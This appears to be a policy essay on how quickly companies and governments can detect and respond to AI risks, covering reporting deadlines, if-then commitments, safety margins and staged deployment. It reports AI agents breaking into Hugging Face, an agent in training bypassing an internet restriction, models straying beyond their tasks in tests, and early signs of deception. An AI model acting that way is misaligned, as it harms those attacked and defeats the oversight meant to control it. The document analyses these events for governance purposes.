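The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, so the report concentrates on new risks from the most capable models. It finds strong evidence for some of these, such as harm from AI-generated media, and much less for others.

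The evidence can change quickly. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which mentions early signs of deception and cheating by AI models, Bengio said several concerns were "only theoretical until this year". But the report appeared in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover that summer's break-ins. If a new edition comes out every February with the same cut-off, its newest evidence will be between two and 14 months old when someone reads it.

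Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments adopt strong rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policies requiring a heavy commitment from government should meet a high standard of evidence. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older technology.

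Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that a high standard delays the rules that would produce the evidence. The existing evidence is also lopsided, in their view. Companies choose what to disclose: when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers study what they can measure, and many of them have worked for the technology companies or taken their money. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. (Nine successes in a row are compatible with a 28 percent chance of failure per flight, by the usual statistical standard.)

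Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as a warning. Both demanded more evidence in order to postpone regulation, and some of their statements are hard to distinguish from recent ones about AI. They also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The tobacco case shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is doing so.

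Their most useful distinction is between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban does. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which will supply some of the missing evidence.

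A simple calculation supports the distinction. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $L$ the harm it would do, $q$ the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{qL}$$

Suppose a harm would cost $10 billion. A reporting rule costs $50 million and, by speeding up the response, prevents a tenth of the harm. The rule is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. A ban that costs $4 billion and prevents 80 percent of the harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent. If experts put the probability at 20 percent, a government should adopt the reporting rule and hold off on the ban. If the harm were ten times as large, as it might be if it were irreversible, the ban would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 percent.

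There is no single answer to how much evidence is needed, and in practice the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for registration, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues object that the group gave regulators no specific role in these measures. Newsom took a similar path, vetoing SB 1047 and a year later signing SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

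Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules and checked which governments had them in February 2025. The EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had only a government institute for AI safety. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of such rules very small compared with the risks. That is probably right for developers, who already do much of this work.

Regulators also have to judge evidence from people with an interest in the outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows the choice towards the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who cite evidence that widens it. It notes that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI. Without such a body, opponents of a rule can dispute almost any warning sign for longer.

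### False alarms

If a government acts on a 5 percent probability of danger, up to 19 out of 20 such measures will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if its policy is sensible. This is a serious problem if the measures are expensive or if people stop listening.

The best-known attempt to count false alarms suggests that they are rare. Hansen and Tickner, in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and concluded that only four were. One was the swine flu of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people before it became clear that the virus was not spreading. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, or nobody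 had regulated anything.

Four out of 88 is not the error rate of regulation, because the sample consists only of published accusations of false alarm. It leaves out false alarms that nobody complained about and regulations that nobody disputed. Classifying the cases takes judgement, and the book argues for more precaution throughout, so its contributors were not neutral. The count of false alarms excludes unsettled cases, although some of them may be false alarms, and cases where the risk was real but the remedy created another risk. A ban can also make a false alarm harder to detect, because nobody can observe whether the banned product would have caused harm.

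If genuine false alarms are rare, that is partly bad news, because it suggests that authorities waited until they were nearly certain before acting, as they did with lead in petrol. Authorities that acted early, on weak evidence, would respond to many false alarms.

AI has had at least one possible false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The mistake, if it was one, delayed access to a soon-obsolete model by nine months, but it also gave sceptics an example to cite against later warnings.

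### The response to the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was close to the standard example of a warning shot, an AI escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's part in it became public on 21 July 2026, and the counts in the table start from that day.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that does not meet stricter controls | 7 August | 17 |
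| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 18 August | 28 |
| OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 28 August | 38 |
| Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training | 31 August | 41 |
| OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 44 |
| A US senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI | by 11 September | at most 52 |
| OpenAI announces a much wider pause after a new incident | by 25 September | at most 66 |
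| The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 69 |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 29 September | 70 |
| The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | by mid-October | about 85 |

The companies responded first, within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause, which covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models the company was preparing to release. Anthropic reported its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's August pause was quick but too weak to solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026)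 reports that OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of response because there was no release to reverse. Internal safety tests found the problem before the public had the model. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

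Governments did less. The accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), but no court can enforce it. By the time the companies signed, a danger that doubled every four months would have grown by about half. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into AI companies on 30 September. The inquiry doesn't belong in the table because it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

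None of the responses up to mid-October was a new binding law. A law proposed on 21 July would apply only from late April 2027, even if it moved as fast as the EU's ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes. The AI Office could act sooner only because legislators had given it powers before anyone knew of these incidents.

These dates don't perfectly fit either side of the fire-alarm debate. As Yudkowsky predicted, people kept arguing about the warning signs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump rejected new guardrails. As Grace predicted, some of them acted anyway. Yudkowsky also expected people to feel foolish for treating AGI as imminent until very near the end. Company heads now talk about it openly, which is evidence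 against his prediction only if the end is not near.

Soares was right that governments would do little at first, but the companies did more than his title suggests. A commenter on his post had raised this possibility in 2022, writing that a warning shot might lead the main laboratories to slow down even if policy did not change. Another commenter reported that a prediction market gave a 7 percent chance that an event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The July break-in looks like such an event.

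It is unclear how much of this response the break-in caused. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, which was a reason for stricter controls even without the attack. Later incidents added to the pressure, so the ten weeks before the accord do not measure how long it took to respond to a single warning.

The 2026 record also gives only response lags, and only for an incident that the victim noticed within days, recorded in detail and could recover from. The warning time, the other side of the inequality, is still unknown because nobody can date a point of no return that has not arrived. The responses of 2026 will look early if something worse follows in five years, but most will look late if it follows in one. If control is lost abruptly, the break-in may prove to have been the only warning, or unrelated to the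 eventual cause. A gradual loss of influence would produce no stolen data or attacker's log, and the most comparable signal so far, the fall in employment among young workers, has not led any company to pause.

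## Faster detection and responses agreed in advance

The companies paused in the summer of 2026 after the damage had occurred, and managers had to decide under pressure what to do. Faster detection would shorten the perception lag, and a trigger, which is an agreement to respond in a set way if certain evidence appears, would shorten the response lag because people would already have chosen the response.

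### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Three laws make AI developers report serious incidents to an authority.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted | learning of the incident | December 2027, with the other high-risk duties |
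| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | providers, to the AI Office and national authorities | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | learning that the model was involved | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | discovering the incident | January 2026 |
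| New York RAISE Act | developers of the largest models, to a new state office | 72 hours | concluding that an incident happened, or having good reason to believe it | January 2027 |

The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. It allows five days for a serious security breach.

All these clocks start when the company knows something. For an authority that depends on the company's report, the perception lag has two parts:

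$$\tau_p = \tau_{\text{discovery}} + \tau_{\text{notice}}$$

A reporting deadline limits only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 54 days after it happened, and the company told the Australian agency 29 days later, on day 83. If a 15-day deadline had applied from day 54, the agency would have heard by day 69. A 72-hour deadline would have brought that forward to day 57, and a 24-hour deadline to day 55. In the New South Wales case, OpenAI took at least 91 days to discover the access and about two to report it, so even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened the total delay by only about a day.

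The definitions also leave gaps. California's law covers an incident only if someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk materializes, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer whose agent read non-public health statistics without injuring anyone would probably not have to report the incident.

A clock that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look too hard, or to be slow to conclude that what they found was an incident. New York's "good reason to believe" test deals with the second problem but not the first. To shorten the discovery time, a law would have to make companies search. If a developer searches its records every $R$ days, and each search finds a given incident with probability $q$, the incident waits on average

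$$R\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

days. Monthly searches that catch half of what is there give an average of 45 days, and weekly ones about 10. Better monthly searches that catch nine incidents in ten would give 18.

Searching works only if the records still exist. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic (2023) promised to keep the inputs and outputs of its more dangerous future models for at least 30 days. A company that deleted its records after 30 days could not have found the Medicare intrusion on day 54. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), goes further, with a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models.

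### Regular reports and embedded evaluators

Incident reports cover only events that somebody has recognised as incidents. Regular reports about the models in use can reveal a danger earlier. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. The facts in a report can be 30 days old at publication, so they may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. A danger that doubles every four months grows more than threefold in that time. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, but those 30 days also start only when the company itself has recognised the risk.

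Liu's proposed reporting duty for AI-run machines would apply to anyone operating in a market, because many suppliers are based abroad. It would also scale with the size of the deployment, so that a small trial doesn't need as much paperwork as a national rollout.

Anthropic writes its Risk Reports itself, which is an obvious weakness. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that the company is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a report is compulsory in two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and omits information that an outside expert would need. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, requests a review, though that review may stay private.

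Embedded evaluators are meant to detect incidents sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Since then, both companies have signed the White House accord, which provides for an outside auditor. METR has also published its October assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and it saw internal evidence for that assessment. The promises are only weeks old, so it is still unknown whether embedded evaluators speed up detection.

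How much time evaluators save will depend largely on whom they are allowed to tell. In the Medicare case, an evaluator who learned of the intrusion at the same time as OpenAI's security team and could warn Australia directly would have saved up to 29 days. If that evaluator had also searched the agents' logs every day, they might have saved most of the 54 days before the intrusion was discovered. An evaluator who needed the company's permission to speak could speed up discovery but not the warning to those affected.

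Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a reasonable start. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or get all their income from AI companies, and they are free to publish any concerns as long as they leave out confidential information.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Even when a warning comes early, someone has to decide how to respond. In an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator makes that decision in advance. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

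His main example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on weapons. The trigger is that the model's advice would give a person without relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not even keep the model.

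People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because it requires little more than some tests until the model arrives and safeguards are needed. Governments could use the same method. Transformer notes that if-then commitments closely resemble the blueprint Bommasani's group proposed for public policy, which would set responses in advance for possible conditions, such as a specific capability or harm.

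The test is the difficult part because developers can't ask volunteers to build and release a real weapon, so they use substitutes. They can give people laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

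### How large the margin must be

A trigger agreed in advance saves the time needed to decide on a response, but safeguards still take time to build, so the trigger has to go off below the danger level. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin for this. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed to have the tests raise an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger. A model that passed the alarm level just after one test could reach four times that level by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 below the expected danger level for growth while staff ran the tests.

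For any trigger, the margin is the growth factor over the longest time that can pass between the alarm level and finished safeguards:

$$M = 2^{(I+E+P)/T}$$

Here $I$ is the time between tests, included in full because the danger may pass the alarm level just after a test. $E$ is the time needed to run and interpret a test, $P$ is the time needed to prepare the safeguards, and $T$ is the doubling time, as before.

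| Case | Time to cover | Margin $M$ | Alarm level as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, 1 month to run them, 8 months to prepare, doubling every 4 months | 12 months | 8 | 12.5% |
| The same, with monthly tests | 10 months | 5.7 | 18% |
| The same as the first, with 4 months to prepare | 8 months | 4 | 25% |
| The same as the first, with safeguards ready beforehand | 4 months | 2 | 50% |
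| The same as the first, doubling every 2 months | 12 months | 64 | 1.6% |

Faster preparation helps more here than more frequent testing, because preparation takes up most of the time. A developer who stops development when the alarm goes off needs a margin of only 2, however long the safeguards take, because nothing grows in the meantime.

Anthropic's sixfold margin in effective compute between the alarm and danger levels relied heavily on its promise to pause. Version 3.4 uses a ninefold annual increase in effective compute to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, crossing the margin takes 9.8 months. Up to three of those months can pass before the next test, which leaves less than seven to run it and prepare the safeguards. If progress doubled in speed, as it might if AI did much of the research, less than two months would remain. That time would only need to cover the test if Anthropic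 paused, but without a pause it would also need to cover preparing the safeguards.

### Anthropic's triggers

One of Anthropic's triggers worked much as intended. In May 2025, the company could no longer make a strong case that its newest model would be little help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards it had promised for that situation, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the policy, Karnofsky credits the commitment with getting many busy departments to cooperate on the safeguards, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

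The promise to pause did not last. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company dropped this. It gave three main reasons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

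- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and developers had more powerful models by the time it ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, so crossing a threshold would not have led to common action.
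- One company could not meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The policy itself adds that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thinks the old trigger also distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model over the next threshold could force a pause, perhaps for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model was below it. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. He also feared that a pause on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

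Williams and Freund accept much of this but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a believable signal because it would have required a sacrifice, and that a report in which the company acknowledges high risk but justifies the release will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding new reports, and argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They still think being honest about the limits is better than making a promise that nobody would keep.

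The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a harsher criticism. It suggests that people in 2020 would have committed to a pause if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. Although hindsight lets anyone choose a trigger that has already been met, the exercise is a useful check on people who keep raising the threshold as AI approaches it.

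Anthropic gives good reasons to think that a single company cannot keep such a promise. Those reasons also show that a voluntary trigger is least reliable when the response is expensive, which is when the trigger matters most. Karnofsky had already written in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

The promise had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. Williams and Freund point out that the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.4 keeps a weaker form of the pledge. Anthropic will delay development if it has a model that can largely automate AI research, cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and has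 clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also says it may pause whenever it thinks fit, as it did with its riskier training in August 2026.

### OpenAI's trigger for hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure to Anthropic's policy. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and had to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". Since OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, a model with a High capability has needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability has needed them during development too.

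On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI reasons that it can withhold the dangerous functions and still offer the rest. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) it announced plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

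OpenAI kept to this trigger better than Anthropic kept to its pause pledge, since it accepted the classification and restricted the model. Those restrictions also demanded much less of the company than a pause would have. They stop users from asking for an attack, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being asked by any user. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test doesn't show how the public version behaves, but it does show that a trigger for misuse needs to be paired with one for a model's own misconduct.

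In both companies, the people who decide whether the trigger has been met work for the firm that stands to lose if it has. The firm can also change the rule. Anthropic has issued eight new versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and it may publish a change on the day it takes effect. Some of these changes were minor, and the policy has to change as the technology does. A notice period of a few months, except for changes that tighten the rules, would at least prevent a company from removing a trigger just before it is met. Outside evaluators could also do the measuring, and the rule could be set by law.

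### Triggers for gradual change

Karnofsky considers if-then commitments unsuitable for risks that build up over many small incidents, because nobody can specify the dangerous moment in advance. Liu nevertheless proposes triggers for responding to the effects of robots on work. In his example, an authority reviews a warehouse operator if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. A review could lead to early notice for workers, retraining that the firm helps to pay for, or protection for particular jobs. Until governments have such data, he would use rougher indicators, such as spending on robots, announced layoffs and regional wages.

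Liu's numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a yearly threshold can miss a slow change. If robot hours rise by 19 percent a year and workers' hours fall by 9 percent, the trigger never goes off, yet after four years robot hours have doubled and workers have lost 31 percent of their hours. A second threshold for the total change since the robots arrived would catch this. Firms could also adjust their reports to stay below either threshold, so Liu wants governments to revise the thresholds regularly.

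His proposal avoids much of Karnofsky's objection because the trigger starts a review, not a ban. If a poor sales year caused the fall in hours, the false alarm will have done little harm.

### Graduated responses and review dates

A low alarm level gives more time to respond but also produces more false alarms. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would pause training after an alarm and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before continuing. This is sensible, but a company that loses money each day it pauses has an incentive to conclude that its test was too cautious.

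A graduated response reduces the cost of a false alarm. If withholding a model costs $100 million a month and an investigation takes two months, a company that withholds the model at once loses $200 million on each false alarm. If it first limits only the risky function to approved users, at $10 million a month, it loses $20 million. But when the danger is real, full protection comes two months later. With a four-month doubling time, the margin then has to be about 1.4 times as large, unless the first step already removes much of the danger. A graduated response therefore has to start earlier.

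Itkin's model of delayed enforcement also supports gradual responses, because sharper ones start to cause swings at shorter delays. But he calls its basic equation "a caricature, not a forecast", so the better argument for gradual responses is that mistakes do less harm.

Review dates help prevent restrictions from outlasting their reasons. If a restriction expires unless someone renews it, its supporters have to show that it is still needed, and its opponents don't have to win a repeal. But the review should not come before there are data on the restriction's effects. Suppose a safeguard takes four months to install and incident data arrive three months late. Reviewers who met after five months would have data only up to the second month, before the safeguard was in place, and would conclude that it had failed. They might then add a second restriction, much as the car dealer kept ordering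 cars while the first ones were on their way. They should wait at least seven months, with a separate trigger for emergencies in the meantime.

Reviewers also need to look beyond recorded harm, because a low count could mean either that the danger was never real or that the restriction contained it. Tests of the model without its safeguards and records of blocked misuse attempts can help tell the two apart.

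## Slowing deployment so that oversight can keep up

Faster reports and prepared triggers can shorten the total lag only so far, because safeguards take time to build and legislatures take time to agree. Meadows concluded that in such cases it is usually easier to slow the growth. Her essay *Leverage Points* (1999) ranks twelve places to intervene in a system, from most to least powerful. It puts the growth rate of reinforcing loops seventh and delays ninth. Meadows wrote that she would have ranked delays highly if they were easier to change, but nobody can do much about how long it takes to grow a forest or build a factory.

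Slower growth gives every balancing loop in the system more time to work, while shortening a delay improves only the loop that contains it. Meadows compared this to driving too fast, when the driver should slow down rather than ask for better brakes.

She also warned that anyone who can change a delay should change it in the right direction. Her example was efforts to move information and money through financial markets faster, which she expected to cause wild swings. For AI, the right direction depends on the feedback loop. Companies should report incidents quickly, because slow reporting delays a balancing loop. Lengthening the time before a new model helps build its successor delays a reinforcing loop, which slows the growth.

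If a danger takes twice as long to double, its growth during a lag falls by as much as if the lag were halved. California's SB 53 took 12 months to go from introduction to taking effect. In that time, a danger that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold.

If every developer instead paused once for six weeks and then continued at the old speed, the danger at any later date would be about 21 percent lower than without the pause. But it would still grow eightfold over the next 12 months, so the lag would be as dangerous as before.

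### Training, release and spread

Developers can slow the training of more capable models, or train them on schedule and release them later or to fewer people. Once a model is released, governments and firms can also slow its diffusion, which happens as people adopt it and other developers match it.

Slowing research, release, or adoption would affect different harms. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a later release would not have stopped them. The loss of entry-level jobs depends mostly on adoption and could continue for years even if nobody trained a better model. Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse by outsiders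 but not harmful actions by a model inside the company.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

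The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Alaga and Schuett described one such tool in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model failed would pause the relevant work. The others would learn of the failure and pause related work too, until everyone had adequate precautions in place. Because one failed test would trigger a pause across the industry, a developer that found a danger wouldn't lose ground by stopping.

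By September, Dario Amodei was calling for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. He believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The evidence available in October was more mixed. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computers, though this is his judgement rather than a measured trend.

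Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers can use extra time to study real examples. He believes an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would do with the time: run the companies more carefully, improve alignment, look inside the models and test them for longer.

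His plan begins with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

### What Anthropic has delayed

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a law and describes what Anthropic has done without one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

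- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Small-scale research continues.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next one more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. This is a trial.

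Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The agency could also block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model.

The wait adds a delay to the reinforcing loop. Suppose a developer needs $c$ months to get from one model to the next, each model brings the same improvement, and work on the successor stops completely during a wait of $w$ months. The doubling time then rises from $T$ to

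$$T' = T\,\frac{c+w}{c}$$

The table uses six months between models and an initial doubling time of four months.

| Wait before a model helps build the next | New doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| 60 days | 5.3 months | 4.8-fold |
| 90 days | 6.0 months | 4.0-fold |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. But the effect grows as AI research speeds up. If automation cut the time between models from six months to one, the doubling time would fall to about 20 days without a wait, but only to about 2.6 months with a 90-day wait. A developer could get around this by improving each model more before releasing it, so the agency would also have to limit how much capability can increase between waits.

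OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want companies to keep building smarter AI.

### Releasing a model in stages

In staged access, a developer gives a model first to testers, then to selected organisations, then to the public through its own servers, and may eventually publish the weights. The developer can stop at any stage before the last. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, reserving its full hacking functions for a small group. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

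Staged deployment helps only if each stage lasts longer than the perception lag. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 users and allows ten times as many each month, and a harm takes two months to notice. By the time anyone notices the harm to the first 1,000 users, 100,000 people are using the model. If each stage lasted three months, the developer would learn of the harm while there were still only 1,000 users and would have a month to decide what to do.

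Even a long first stage can miss misuse, because the selected organisations are mostly trustworthy and their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals will try. But they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get a similar one.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that keeping a capability out of people's hands for good is unrealistic, because matching an existing model soon becomes much cheaper, and that society should use the buffer to prepare.

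The lag between the best closed models and models with published weights gives a rough measure of that interval. Epoch AI estimated it at about four months in May 2026. In July, the British AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. A model that matches another on tests may still be less useful in practice, so the real interval could be somewhat longer.

Defenders can do some things in that time but not others, judging by how long comparable tasks have taken.

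| Task | Time it took | Done within 4 months? | Done within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia confirms the weakness in its Medicare portal after OpenAI's email | 5 days | yes | yes |
| OpenAI changes ChatGPT to satisfy Italy's data protection authority | 4 weeks | yes | yes |
| Researchers run and publish a trial of AI help with laboratory work | about 8 months | no | no |
| The EU bans AI systems for sexual deepfakes | about 9 months | no | no |
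| California introduces SB 53 and brings it into effect | 12 months | no | no |

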